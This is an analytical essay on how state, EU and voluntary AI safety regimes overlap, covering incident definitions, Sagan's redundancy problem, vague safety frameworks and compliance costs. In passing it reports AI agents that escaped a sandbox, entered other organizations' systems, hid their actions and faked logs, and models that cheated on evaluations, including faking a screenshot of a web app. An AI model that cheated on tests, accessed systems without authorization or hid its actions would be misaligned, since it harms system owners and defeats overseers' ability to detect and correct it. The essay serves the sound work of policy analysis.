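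Voluntary disclosure also went into far more detail than the state laws require. The METR and Redwood investigation, which no regulator had ordered, described how many agents took part, how they communicated and how they hid what they had done.

But OpenAI set the limits of that investigation. The researchers could examine only the 18 days from June 26 to July 13, although the company had noticed irregular activity in May. They agreed not to look into how well its safeguards had worked, how far the security failures went, or how effectively OpenAI had investigated and fixed the problem. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the policy group Encode AI, told Mission Local that it remains an open question "what OpenAI knew and when the company knew it". Members of Congress asked for key records but received little in response.

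Arnold and Llerena had listed many of the missing facts in July. They wanted to know how hard the sandbox was to escape, how long OpenAI took to detect the breach, whether earlier incidents should have alerted it, and how quickly it told the people affected. These questions concern the company's conduct more than the model's abilities, and companies have the least reason to answer them voluntarily. The Commission asked similar questions in November. Voluntary disclosure was fast and provided technical detail, and so far the law has added the power to demand the rest. It isn't yet public whether the AI Office is getting good answers.

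A system based on goodwill also treats companies unfairly. Arnold and Llerena point out that a developer that volunteers information attracts more scrutiny than one that keeps quiet. In September OpenAI announced an internal framework for reporting misbehavior by its models faster. Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* counted 19 published cases by mid-October. A rival that has published none may have safer models, weaker monitoring or a more cautious legal department, and an outsider can't tell which.

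### Attempts to close the gap

OpenAI's leaders opposed SB 1047 in 2024, but in August 2026, after the breach, the company asked California to strengthen SB 53. It may sincerely want a better law. It also has a commercial reason to ask, since it now discloses more than SB 53 requires and would benefit if competitors had to do the same.

No amendment to the act's incident definition appears to have become law by early December. The legislature's session ended on August 31, three weeks after the hearing, and the next one begins on December 7. The governor's office released its next steps on mandatory safety standards in November, but Newsom leaves office in early January, so his successor will decide what to do with them. A bill that passes in 2027 would take effect in January 2028, unless legislators made it effective immediately by a two-thirds vote.

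Arnold and Llerena want the states to require a report when an event is likely to change what the government or the public believes about the risks, rather than when it meets a list of contested conditions. Such events would include unexpected behavior, signs of advanced ability in biology or hacking, and failures of safety or security. Theft of a model or loss of control would count even if nobody was hurt. Arnold and Llerena also want agencies to have the power to refine the rules and investigate.

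This test would easily cover the Hugging Face breach, and probably the wiki. It might also cover the false tip in Philadelphia, which was unexpected, and many smaller oddities. With thousands of agents at work every day, a company could send Cal OES more reports than its staff could read. Arnold and Llerena anticipate some of this and suggest letting companies combine and anonymize reports, and using periodic reports where no quick response is needed. They would also set minimum standards for risk assessments, because having to report whatever they find gives companies a reason not to look for problems.

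A narrower amendment could add one category to the existing list, for models that gain unauthorized access to someone else's computer systems. That would have covered the incidents involving Hugging Face, the three organizations whose systems Claude entered, and the Medicare portal, without any argument about deception or catastrophic risk. It would miss a case like RubyGems if the agents only collected public information.

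Neither version helps if the developer doesn't notice the incident. The Next Web observes that none of the monitoring in place caught the agents on the German wiki, and that the people who found them had no duty to look. A law would also have to require developers to monitor models inside the company and to keep records that someone else can check.

If California widens its definition alone, it will undo some of the uniformity that New York adopted in March. A developer would have to report some breaches to Cal OES but not to New York or Illinois, and companies could fairly call that fragmentation. The wider definition would also be the first difference between the state acts to give an overseer something new to examine since Illinois added its audit.

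## How one regime can weaken another

Adding an overseer can also make existing safeguards less effective. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, experts urged Congress to put more guards at American nuclear sites. The political scientist Scott Sagan warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that extra guards could make the sites less secure. He described three ways in which safeguards, which Landau's arithmetic treats as independent, can interfere with each other. A new safeguard can cause a failure that disables all the others. Guards can relax because someone else is watching. And the people running a dangerous operation can take more risks because they feel protected.

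### Jet engines, aspirin bottles and O-rings

Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* reproduces several of Sagan's examples. An extra jet engine can keep an airliner flying if the others stop, but it can also explode or catch fire and destroy the rest. Sagan supposes that 40% of engine failures are destructive in this way. If each engine failed on one flight in ten, an invented rate far worse than any real engine's, a two-engine plane would crash on 8.2% of flights, because at least one engine would fail destructively on 7.84% (1 − 0.96²) and both would simply stop on 0.36% (0.06²).

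| Engines | Chance of a crash |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0% |
| 2 | 8.2% |
| 3 | 11.5% |
| 4 | 15.1% |

A second engine makes the plane safer, but with three engines it is less safe than with one. Boeing did a similar analysis using the reliability of real engines and chose two for its 777.

Such connections can be hard to foresee. Arms Control Wonk's *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2009), a blog post, retells a story from an earlier book by Sagan about the American radar base at Thule, which watched for Soviet missiles. The Air Force kept a B-52 bomber flying above the base so that, if the radar went silent, the crew could check whether an attack had destroyed it. The bomber crashed about seven miles away. If it had hit the radar, the United States might have concluded that a nuclear attack had begun.

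People, unlike engines, may take less care when they know that they have backups. Sagan calls this "social shirking". Norman (2004), in *With safety and security, more can be less*, illustrates it with NASA's Genesis spacecraft, which crashed apparently because someone had installed its switches upside down. More than 100 people had reviewed the spacecraft. Norman suspects that they missed the mistake partly because there were so many of them, though he has no direct evidence.

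Sagan's simplest example of people taking more risks is the childproof aspirin cap. He cites research that found that laws requiring the caps led to more child poisonings, because parents left the bottles outside the medicine cabinet.

He interprets the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 the same way. A joint in its booster rocket had two rubber seals (O-rings) so that the second would hold if the first leaked. The night before the launch, engineers worried that the cold would slow the first seal. Four senior managers at Thiokol, the rocket's manufacturer, had supported a delay, but changed their minds after a NASA official reminded them of the second seal. The cold made both seals fail. Others attribute the loss more to pressure to launch, or to a culture that had come to accept risky flights as normal.

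### How strong these effects are

Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replied that there were no public data on the strength of Sagan's effects, and that Sagan's results depended heavily on his assumptions. In Sagan's model of shirking, a single guard is 75% effective, and each added guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Bunn instead assumed that each added guard lowers it by 15% of its current level. The table shows the whole force's effectiveness under each assumption.

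| Guards | Sagan's assumption | Bunn's alternative |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% |

In Sagan's version, two guards is the best number and six are useless. Bunn finds his own version more plausible because many nuclear sites employ large guard forces, which the sites' managers evidently don't consider useless.

Bunn also points out that extra guards can make the others more effective. Guards who might run away if they expected to be hopelessly outnumbered may stand and fight as part of a larger force. A state's small AI office might likewise be more willing to challenge one of the world's richest companies if EU regulators and two other states' offices were asking the same questions.

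Bunn adds a danger that Sagan left out, which is that when many sites have to hire guards quickly, they compete for the same recruits and may lower their standards. Similarly, New York's office, the Illinois auditors and the AI Office will all want people who understand frontier models, and there aren't many of them.

Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, tested Sagan's ideas in a computer simulation where managers keep hiring guards until a site seems safe enough. Each new guard gave terrorists another chance to place an insider, so security rose at first and then fell. Neither shirking nor extra risk-taking reversed the gains by itself, though shirking wasted effort and risk-taking left the managers with more dangerous facilities to protect. Security recovered when the managers also improved their ability to supervise the guards.

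These results also depend on assumptions. For example, Ghaffarzadegan assumed that shirking could not reduce a guard's effectiveness by more than 45%. Still, the results suggest that failures with a shared cause deserve the most attention.

### Three overseers with a shared cause

If three independent overseers each miss one serious event in five, all three will miss the same event 1 time in 125. But if a quarter of each overseer's misses have a cause that affects all three, such as a company report that leaves out the event, all three will miss at least 1 event in 20. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured the miss rate of any AI regulator.

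Each overseer misses 20% of events, and a quarter of those misses have a shared cause, so all three miss the same 5% of events. To reach 20% overall, each must also independently miss about 15.8% of the remaining events. All three will miss about 0.4% of those remaining events (0.158³). The joint miss rate is therefore about 5.4%, nearly seven times the rate in the independent case.

| Overseers | All miss, if independent | All miss, if a quarter of misses share a cause |
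|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 7.4% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 5.4% |
| 4 | 0.16% | 5.1% |

A second overseer is still well worth having, but a third helps only a little and a fourth hardly at all, because the miss rate stays at or above 5% however many overseers depend on the same report. If the shared part were halved, so that it explained one miss in eight, the miss rate for three overseers would fall to about 3.1%. A regulator with money for one more safeguard should therefore probably fund a separate source of information before another reader of the same documents.

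### The same documents and the same testers

AI regulators rely on much of the same information. The EU's Code of Practice and all three state acts depend on safety frameworks that the companies write themselves. CSIS notes that Anthropic also published a transparency framework in 2025 as a recommendation to legislators. A bad industry practice can therefore spread to several regimes at once.

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's framework scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%.

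The low totals partly reflect the standard, since aviation has had decades to develop its methods. The weaknesses that nearly all the companies share matter more here. Most scored close to zero on commitments to look for unidentified risks, and all scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. If a new kind of danger appears and no company's framework includes a search for it, regulators in California, New York, Illinois and the EU could all read the frameworks carefully and still miss it.

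If a model cheated on a dangerous-capability test and nobody noticed, every regulator that received the result would get the same wrong answer. Arnold and Llerena cite a METR report, which found that models "routinely attempted to cheat on our hardest evaluation tasks". METR caught one model that was asked to update a web app and instead took a screenshot of a fake version.

Outside testers reduce this problem if they design their own tests, but only a few organizations do this work with deep access to the models. CSIS reports that CAISI has agreements to test models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. The UK AI Security Institute tests many of the same companies' models. METR runs its own evaluations and also helped investigate the Hugging Face breach. Using the same few testers makes sense while expertise is scarce, but an error in one organization's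 methods could distort the assessments used under several regimes.

The clearest shared cause so far is in the law. The three states define a critical safety incident identically, and as Cal OES reads that definition, none of them would have required the Hugging Face breach to be reported.

AI safety measures can also create danger, as the Thule bomber did. For example, the UK AI Security Institute's test of Claude Mythos 5 led to an attack on a real software project.

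### Has any regulator deferred to another?

No public evidence shows that an AI regulator has done less because it expected another to do more. Cal OES said it didn't require a report on the Hugging Face breach because of the wording of SB 53, and didn't mention the AI Office. No state has used its recognition clause to accept a federal report in place of the one its own law requires. The Commission kept asking OpenAI for information after METR and Redwood had published their investigation, which is the opposite of what one would expect from a regulator leaving the work to others.

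The lack of observed shirking so far is weak evidence that it won't happen. Two of the three state acts aren't yet in force, and the AI Office has had enforcement powers only since August 2026. Outsiders would also struggle to see one regulator deferring to another, because officials rarely announce that they have decided not to open a file. After 2027, researchers could look for deference by comparing how often Cal OES and the New York office ask follow-up questions about the same incident. If one office nearly always asks while the other almost always waits, the second may be relying on the first.

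There is no good evidence that AI developers take more risks because regulators are watching. OpenAI switched off its models' cyber filters and relied on a sandbox, much as NASA relied on the space shuttle's second O-ring to back up the first. But OpenAI did this to get an accurate test, and both safeguards were its own rather than a regulator's.

Governor Newsom raised a related worry in his 2024 veto message on SB 1047, which KQED quotes. He argued that regulating only the most expensive, large-scale models could give the public "a false sense of security". The same objection could apply to SB 53, which he signed a year later, because it also has a compute threshold. If voters and legislators believe that four laws already cover frontier AI, they may see less need to fix the gaps.

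### When a promise becomes enforceable

California's law could weaken developers' voluntary safety promises by making them binding. It lets the state fine a large developer for breaking its own safety framework, but the developer decides what the framework promises. The attorney general could check a promise to pause development if a model scores above 60% on a named test, but would have nothing definite to check in a promise to "consider appropriate measures." A developer could therefore reduce its risk of a fine by making vaguer promises.

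The first public dispute of this kind began about a month after SB 53 took effect. In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and its first to reach the "high" risk level for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused the company of breaking the framework (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). The group said that a model at that level needed safeguards against behavior such as deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities, and that OpenAI didn't appear to have put them in place before the release.

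OpenAI said it had complied. It called the wording of its framework "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the safety report released with the model. It read the framework as requiring the extra safeguards only if a model combined high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI believed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability, but said it had no definitive way to measure it and relied on indirect tests and its own experts' judgment.

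The Midas Project replied that an earlier, less capable OpenAI model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously, and that OpenAI should have settled any ambiguity before the release. Nathan Calvin of Encode, who had read the documents, wrote that the wording "doesn't look ambiguous to me". California's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no public decision appears to have settled who was right.

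Whoever was right, the unclear wording gave OpenAI a defense it would not have had under a precise rule. A lawyer at another company could conclude that every threshold in the next framework should include words like "where appropriate". OpenAI could also have avoided the dispute by openly rewriting the rule, as SB 53 allows. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, told Nolan that the alleged violation was embarrassing because the law requires so little.

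### Are the frameworks getting vaguer?

Several companies have weakened their promises. Stelling and colleagues found revisions that made commitments less specific or weaker without clear justification. They also found phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" attached to major decisions, including whether to pause development. In its latest AI Safety Index, which KQED reported on in July 2026, the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause if their models approached certain danger levels.

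This fits the theory that legal liability encourages vagueness, but the timing suggests other causes. Stelling and colleagues scored the frameworks in 2025, before SB 53 took effect. Companies could have anticipated the law, but vague language was already common when breaking a promise carried no fine.

Competition may be a better explanation. A company that pauses alone loses customers to rivals that don't, and several of the frameworks measure risk relative to what competitors have released, so each company can lower its standards because another already has. Some changes may also be sensible corrections, because companies wrote their first thresholds before anyone knew which tests would be informative. Stelling and colleagues accept that leaving room for judgment can be practical while the science is uncertain.

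The fines are also small. California can charge at most $1 million for one violation, which a developer with $5 billion in yearly revenue takes in within two hours. The legal fees and bad publicity from a lawsuit would hurt a company more, so the law could still affect how companies write, but the threat of a fine alone probably doesn't explain why four of them retreated from pausing.

A better test would compare versions of each framework from before and after January 2026, and compare large developers under SB 53 with companies outside it. If the covered companies' frameworks became vaguer faster than the others, the law would be a more likely cause. Meta's and OpenAI's competitors all face similar market pressures, so a general drift toward vagueness wouldn't show whether the law or the market caused it.

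Europe's rules might limit the problem or hide it. A signer of the Code of Practice has to give the AI Office a framework that meets specified criteria, and much of that filing can remain confidential. A company could therefore give the AI Office precise thresholds and publish vaguer ones in California, leaving the public and the American states with only the vague version. New York's requirement to describe practices "in detail" may discourage this once it takes effect.

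Supporters of the state laws can reply that enforceable duties also make it harder to drop a promise quietly. Before SB 53, a company could edit its framework without telling anyone why. Stelling and colleagues note that outsiders can't easily distinguish a sensible revision from a weakening without a record of the changes and the reasons for them. California now requires large developers to publish both, so a company that deletes a promise to pause must publicly explain why.

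The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute gives this reply some support. Critics could compare OpenAI's conduct with a published text, and the possibility of a fine made the comparison newsworthy. However, the law helps much more when the original promise is clear. If a company promises only to take "appropriate measures", it can do less next year without changing the text, so it has no change to disclose. California could close this loophole by requiring a few measurable commitments in every framework, but it would then have to decide what they should be.

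### Risk summaries that stay with the state

Limits on sharing information are another problem. Of the three states, only New York expressly lets officials share companies' summaries of the risks from internal use.

A summary might describe a sudden advance in automating AI research, or deception that doesn't qualify as a reportable incident. Arnold and Llerena expect the federal government to take charge of any serious threat to national security, because states often lack the expertise and political authority. They think this information is much less useful "if locked away in a state agency in Illinois".

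Suppose the developer in San Francisco trains a model above 10^26 operations and uses it only in its own offices there. In its next summary to Cal OES, the developer reports that the model has become far better at breaking into computer networks. Cal OES may not be able to share this warning. New York's office is the only one that clearly could, but it gets no summary because New York's act doesn't cover a model that stays in California.

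The state acts don't stop the developer from telling federal officials itself, and CAISI might learn of the model's abilities through its testing agreement. But a company that has filed its summary with California could reasonably feel that it has told the government, and federal officials might assume that the states would warn them about anything serious. This would be a new form of Sagan's shirking problem, because both would be relying on the states to pass on a warning that the states may not be able to give.

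The summaries may describe unreleased products and security weaknesses, so sharing them widely would increase the risk of a leak that could help competitors or hackers. Companies might also write less if they expected many agencies to read the summaries. California and Illinois could address most of these concerns with a narrow exception that lets officials share a summary with CAISI or a national security agency when it describes a serious danger, and requires the recipient to keep it confidential.

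### American restrictions and British tests

The clearest cases of one regime interrupting another involve US government restrictions on foreign access to models. The export-control directive of June 12, 2026, covered Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. According to Anthropic, it banned access by foreign nationals in the United States and abroad, including the company's own foreign employees. CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* explains that the directive didn't order a general shutdown.

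Anthropic took both models offline for everyone to ensure it complied (ABC News, *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline*, 2026). The restrictions lasted 18 days. The administration lifted them on June 30 after a Commerce Department review of the national security concerns (Miller, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, 2026).

Taken literally, a ban on access by any foreign national would have covered British staff at the UK AI Security Institute, most of the AI Office's experts and any foreign safety researchers at Anthropic. Neither the company nor the government appears to have announced an exemption for allied governments' testers. It isn't known whether the directive stopped a test, but any interruption was short, since the institute was testing Mythos 5 in July.

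The problem returned in September without a formal order. Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, reports that Anthropic had for the first time released a model without giving it to the institute. On September 22, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, relays a Politico report that the White House had asked both companies not to share these models with the institute until American authorities had tested them.

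The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to Politico's sources. A senior official defended it by saying that "they're American companies" and that this was the policy for every new frontier model. The government understandably wanted the first look at a model that might be very good at hacking. But the institute had typically tested models before their release, when a company can still fix a problem before it reaches the public.

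A company could have met both demands by waiting for the American review, giving the model to the British testers and then releasing it. But it would have had to delay the launch for a test that no law requires. When two voluntary regimes compete for the same few weeks, a company has good reason to comply with its own government's regime and skip the foreign one.

The request also removed one of the few checks that don't depend on the company's own account of its model. In the illustrative arithmetic, this would increase the share of misses with a common cause, even though the number of regimes stayed the same. American officials could also lose access to expertise, since Arnold and Llerena describe the institute as a possible trusted source of it for them.

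The administration then changed its mind. *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters story carried by The Straits Times, cites an October 11 Telegraph report that companies could again give the institute early access without coming into conflict with the administration. The White House and the two companies did not immediately comment. The institute still has no legal power to demand a model, so a new request from Washington could interrupt its work again.

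## Whether compliance takes safety staff away from safety work

Complying with AI safety regimes also takes up the time of a small group of people. The researchers who test a frontier model for dangerous abilities are often the only ones who can explain the results to a regulator, so filings leave them less time for testing. How much this matters depends on how many documents the regimes require, how much of each one is new, and who has to write it.

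### One developer's output in 2028

Suppose the developer in San Francisco releases two new frontier models in 2028, the first year when every state duty applies. It has signed the Code of Practice, its staff use unreleased models in all three states, and the White House Accord is still in force. The table leaves out incident reports because nobody can know how many there will be. "Reusable" means one document can serve several regimes. "Adaptable" means the company can reuse the analysis but has to rewrite or add to it.

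| Output | Number | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Published safety framework for the three states | 1 | Reusable |
| Safety framework for the AI Office | 1 | Adaptable from the published one |
| State transparency reports | 2 | Reusable; a system card counts |
| Model Reports for the AI Office | 2, plus perhaps 2 updates | Adaptable from system cards, with much more detail |
| Summaries of risks from internal use | 12 (4 for each state) | Reusable |
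| Ownership statements for New York and Illinois | 1 or 2 | New |
| Outside evaluations under the Code | 2 | Adaptable if the company already uses outside testers |
| Illinois audit | 1 | New |
| Audit under the White House Accord | 1 | New, unless one auditor can do both |

This comes to 23 to 26 outputs, but twelve of them are the same four summaries sent to three states. KPMG's comparison, *State AI Safety Laws* (2026), lists a three-month schedule for all three states. Cal OES accepts the summaries through its online portal, so sending one should be quick once someone has written it.

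Lawyers and accountants can do some of the remaining compliance work. They can prepare the ownership statements without any knowledge of AI. But a private company that keeps raising money may have to file them often, because the New York State Senate's text requires a new statement after any material change.

Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) notes that the California, New York and EU rules require many of the same documents, including risk assessments and governance frameworks. The Illinois audit is the clearest addition. Someone on the safety team will have to find records for the auditor and explain them. The company then has 30 days to publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the audit report, according to KPMG, and must keep the full report for as long as the model is in use plus five years.

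The audit can't replace the Code's outside evaluations, because an auditor checks whether the company followed its framework, while an evaluator tests the model. The audit might replace the Accord's audit, but the Accord's signers haven't announced what their auditors will examine.

Small differences between the laws also take time to check, and even professionals get them wrong. KPMG's table shows no administration fee in New York, though the amended act imposes one. It also lists California's act as covering only models developed or used in the state, while the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) shows that SB 53 has no such limit. A developer's lawyers therefore have to read the statutes themselves, but this takes little of safety researchers' time unless the lawyers need technical answers.

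### What the evaluators have to write

The Model Reports for the AI Office probably take more of the safety team's time than anything else in the table. Under the safety chapter by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, each report must include:

- every test result relevant to the model's systemic risks, with an account of how the company ran and scored the test
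- at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each of those tests
- a detailed justification for why the risks are acceptable, and the foreseeable conditions under which it would no longer hold
- a broad description of how the company intends to develop the model further over the next six months

Only the people who ran the tests can write most of this documentation, but it is hard to say how much of it is just paperwork. A team that has to write down the conditions under which its safety argument would fail may discover that it never tested for one of them. The random samples from the tests let an outsider check whether a model failed a dangerous task because it lacked the ability or because a bug interrupted it.

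The Code also requires some work that is plainly safety work. Its third appendix, in the Future of Life Institute's online copy, calls for giving evaluators enough time and suggests that at least 20 business days is appropriate for most tests. A company might record that time as a cost of complying with European law, though the evaluators would spend it looking for dangers.

Several clauses reduce how much a company has to write. It can refer to reports it has already sent, cover several related models in one report, and keep relying on earlier assessments that are still appropriate. It can skip a six-month update if the model hasn't changed or if it will release a more capable one within a month. It must keep records of its main safety decisions but doesn't have to compile them until the AI Office asks.

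A company can combine some of the American and European work too. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) proposes one kind of report on internal use that would suit California, New York and the EU. The report covers two dangers, a model that misbehaves by itself and an employee who misuses one. For each, the company explains whether the model or person has the means, motive and opportunity to do serious harm. The company can cite recent tests that are still valid, and a quarterly report can mostly repeat the last one if little has changed.

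They would concentrate the effort on moments when the risk changes. If a new internal model seriously undermines the company's earlier safety argument, the company would send a full update within 14 days. A fixed quarterly schedule can miss such a model. Anthropic used Claude Mythos Preview internally for six weeks before announcing it in April 2026, and a model with a similar history could enter internal use and be released between two quarterly summaries. Staff would have written both summaries on time, but neither would have provided any warning about the model before its release.

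Delaney and colleagues describe their proposal as a gold standard that exceeds the legal minimum in several respects, so a company that followed it could spend less time on duplicated work but more time on compliance overall.

### Cost figures from other fields

*Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* (O'Keefe and Frazier 2026), a working paper from the Institute for Law & AI, collects several figures on the cost of regulation. All come from other fields, so they are only indirect evidence on whether Omaar is right that duplicate rules take money from safety research.

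| Rules | Estimated cost | Difference from frontier AI laws |
|---|---|---|
| All regulation, average US firm | 1.34% of labor costs | Covers every kind of rule |
| California's consumer privacy act | About $55 billion at the start | Official estimate for a law that covers far more companies |
| Financial crime rules, US and Canada | $61 billion a year | Comes from a company that sells compliance tools |
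| Financial crime rules at HSBC, around 2015 | $750–800 million a year, equal to a quarter of its US operating budget | One bank under unusual scrutiny |
| Quality rules for nuclear plants | 23% more for concrete, 41% more for steel | Cost of building to a standard |

The nuclear figures are the least relevant to the state acts. O'Keefe and Frazier separate administrative costs, such as producing documents, from substantive ones, such as redesigning a product. The state acts mostly impose administrative costs, since they let each company set its own limits on risk. The EU's rules impose more of both kinds.

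The average burden of all regulation is low, but the burden on a few people can still be large. Suppose a developer's 5,000 employees spend an average of 1.34% of their time on regulation of every kind, the equivalent of 67 full-time jobs. If frontier safety rules account for a tenth of this, that work equals fewer than seven full-time jobs and would have little effect on the company as a whole. But if all of it fell to a team of 50 evaluators, it would take up about 13% of their time.

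Security chiefs at banks are a closer comparison, because they are also specialists who answer to several overseers. The Bank Policy Institute, a trade group for large American banks, has told Congress that its members' security chiefs spend 30% to 50% of their time on compliance and dealing with examiners, and that their teams spend as much as 70%. The group campaigns for simpler rules, which the members who supplied the figures also want. "Compliance" may also include work that a good security team would do anyway, such as testing its defenses. Still, the figures suggest that compliance can take up a much larger share of specialists' time than a company-wide average implies.

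*Regulatory Fragmentation* (2025), by the economists Kalmenovitz, Lowry and Volkova, measures how far several US federal agencies oversee the same subjects, using the text of the Federal Register, the government's daily record of rules and notices. Companies more exposed to this overlap had higher costs and lower productivity, profits and growth. Repetition explained some of the effect, but inconsistency between agencies explained more.

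If the same is true of AI, New York probably saved developers a good deal when it adopted California's definitions, even though it still requires its own filings. The differences between American and European rules would cost more than the repetition among the states. But the study covers federal agencies and companies across the economy, so it can't show how a safety team is affected when three states require the same summary. Lower profits also don't show whether a company cut safety research or something else.

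### When rules create safety jobs

Rules can also bring people and money into safety work. Measure 8.2 of the Code requires a signer's management bodies to oversee the allocation of appropriate resources to those responsible for managing systemic risk. These resources include staff, money, information and computing power.

Computing power may be the most valuable of these. Safety researchers need the same chips as the teams training the next product, which usually has the stronger commercial case. Under the Code, a safety lead who needs a thousand chips for a test can cite a commitment the company has signed. The Code also presumes that a company has allocated responsibility properly if, among other steps, it puts at least one executive with no research or product duties in charge of supporting and monitoring risk management. That executive would have less reason to drop a test to keep a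 launch on schedule.

Measure 8.2 is weak because it requires only "appropriate" resources. The Code sets no minimum number of staff or share of computing power, so a company could keep its current budget and call it appropriate. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a report on how to interpret these duties, gives a detailed checklist for dividing responsibilities but covers resources in less depth. The American acts are weaker still, because they require a large developer to describe its internal governance but not to fund it.

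New compliance jobs also don't increase the number of safety experts, at least at first. If Anthropic hires an evaluator from OpenAI to write its Model Reports, the industry has one fewer evaluator running tests. Over several years, higher demand should attract more people into the field. A company could also hire technical writers and project managers, who are much easier to find, and leave researchers to check the drafts.

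Much of the paperwork also records things that the major developers did before any law required them, such as publishing safety frameworks. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang et al., 2025) collects passages from companies' public documents that match the safety measures in a draft of the Code. A matching passage doesn't prove that a company does what it describes or keeps records in the form the AI Office wants, but a company that does both has less extra work to do to comply.

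CSET expects companies that sign the Code to have a lighter administrative burden than those that prove their compliance in some other way, because regulators will presume that a company following the Code complies with the Act. But according to the Code's opening section, following it isn't "conclusive evidence" of compliance, so a signer still needs records to support its case if the AI Office disagrees.

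### Giving the paperwork to AI

O'Keefe and Frazier generally take opposite sides on how strictly to regulate AI, but both argue that AI will make compliance cheaper. Their examples include running safety tests, compiling and filing transparency reports, monitoring for incidents, following changes in the law and answering regulators' questions.

Frontier developers are unusually well placed to benefit from using AI for compliance paperwork, because they have the best models and pay less than anyone else to run them. A current model can easily convert one internal-use summary into three state filings or check a draft Model Report against the Code's list of contents.

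O'Keefe and Frazier don't expect the cost of compliance to fall to zero. Some red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses, depends on human judgment. AI also can't shorten a waiting period set by law, such as a hypothetical rule that a company wait six months before sharing a model's weights.

The duties that are easiest to automate are mostly duplicates. A model can quickly produce a third version of a document, but someone still has to decide whether the risk it describes is acceptable. Automation therefore weakens the argument that overlapping state filings take safety staff away from safety work, but it saves less of the time that a new kind of assessment requires.

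Relying on AI to write these documents is also risky. Agents faked their logs in the Hugging Face breach. If a similar agent drafted a company's incident report from faked logs, the report could mislead every regulator that received it. A researcher would have to check the draft against evidence the agent couldn't change, which might take longer than writing the report.

Filings that are easy to produce could also overwhelm the offices that read them. A company that can produce a 300-page report in an hour has little reason to keep it short. O'Keefe and Frazier suggest that regulators should also automate some of their work but leave many decisions to people.

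O'Keefe and Frazier's most unusual proposal is a law that takes effect only once AI can do most of the work of complying with it. In their example, a rule on exporting dangerous models would begin a month after the Secretary of Commerce found that an automated test could identify the models the rule covers, with error rates of at most 1% and a price of at most $10,000 per model. This would help smaller companies most, since a large developer can already afford human experts. But they acknowledge that the danger might arrive before the tool is ready. Most companies covered by the current state laws are rich enough that the savings from waiting would be small compared with the harm a late rule could do to the public.

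### An illustrative calculation

All the hours in this table are invented to show how much document reuse could matter to the developer in San Francisco in 2028. They count only the time of safety staff. "No reuse" means the company writes new documents for each regime.

| Work | Hours with no reuse | Hours with reuse |
|---|---|---|
| Safety frameworks | 4 × 300 = 1,200 | 300 + 100 for EU additions = 400 |
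| Reports on two models | 2 × (3 × 200 for the states + 600 for the EU) = 2,400 | 2 × (600 for the EU + 50 for one state version) = 1,300 |
| Internal-use summaries | 12 × 80 = 960 | 4 × 80 + 8 × 5 = 360 |
| Help for outside evaluators | 2 × 150 = 300 | 300 |
| Illinois and Accord audits | 2 × 400 = 800 | 400 + 100 = 500 |
| Total | 5,660 | 2,860 |

At 1,800 working hours a year, the developer needs about 3.1 full-time people without reuse and 1.6 with it. In a safety team of 100, that is 3.1% or 1.6% of the team's time.

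The company would do some of this work without the regimes. If it would have spent 1,100 hours on a framework and two system cards anyway, the regimes add about 1,760 hours with reuse, or roughly one person's working year.

The extra copies of the summaries take just 40 of the 2,860 hours. On these numbers, replacing the three state acts with one would hardly help the safety team if the company already reused its documents, though it would help the lawyers. The reports on the two models take 1,300 hours, mostly for the EU, and no American law could remove the EU portion.

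Report writing could disrupt safety work more if it is concentrated just before a release. If ten evaluators had to write one model's reports in the two weeks before its release, 650 hours of writing would fill 81% of their 800 working hours, just when they should be running the final tests. The Code eases this somewhat by letting a signer acting in good faith deliver the full Model Report up to 15 business days late if it first sends an interim version justifying the release.

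If the real hours were ten times higher, compliance would take about 16% of the team's time even with reuse, and Omaar's complaint would be much stronger. To replace the invented numbers with real ones, companies would have to record how long each document takes, which regime it is for, and whether a researcher, a lawyer or an AI agent did the work. They would also have to record which tests they delayed or cancelled as a result, because a researcher who writes a report during a quiet week may not be putting off any safety work.

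The Illinois audit is a good chance to collect some of this evidence. Developers could start recording their safety teams' hours in 2027, before the audits begin, and compare them with the hours in 2028, adjusting for the number of models released and any new duties that start in the same year. If a safety team spent 400 hours on the audit and ran as many tests as before, the audit probably took little from safety work. If the team ran fewer tests, the auditors' findings would help show whether the audit was worth the lost testing.
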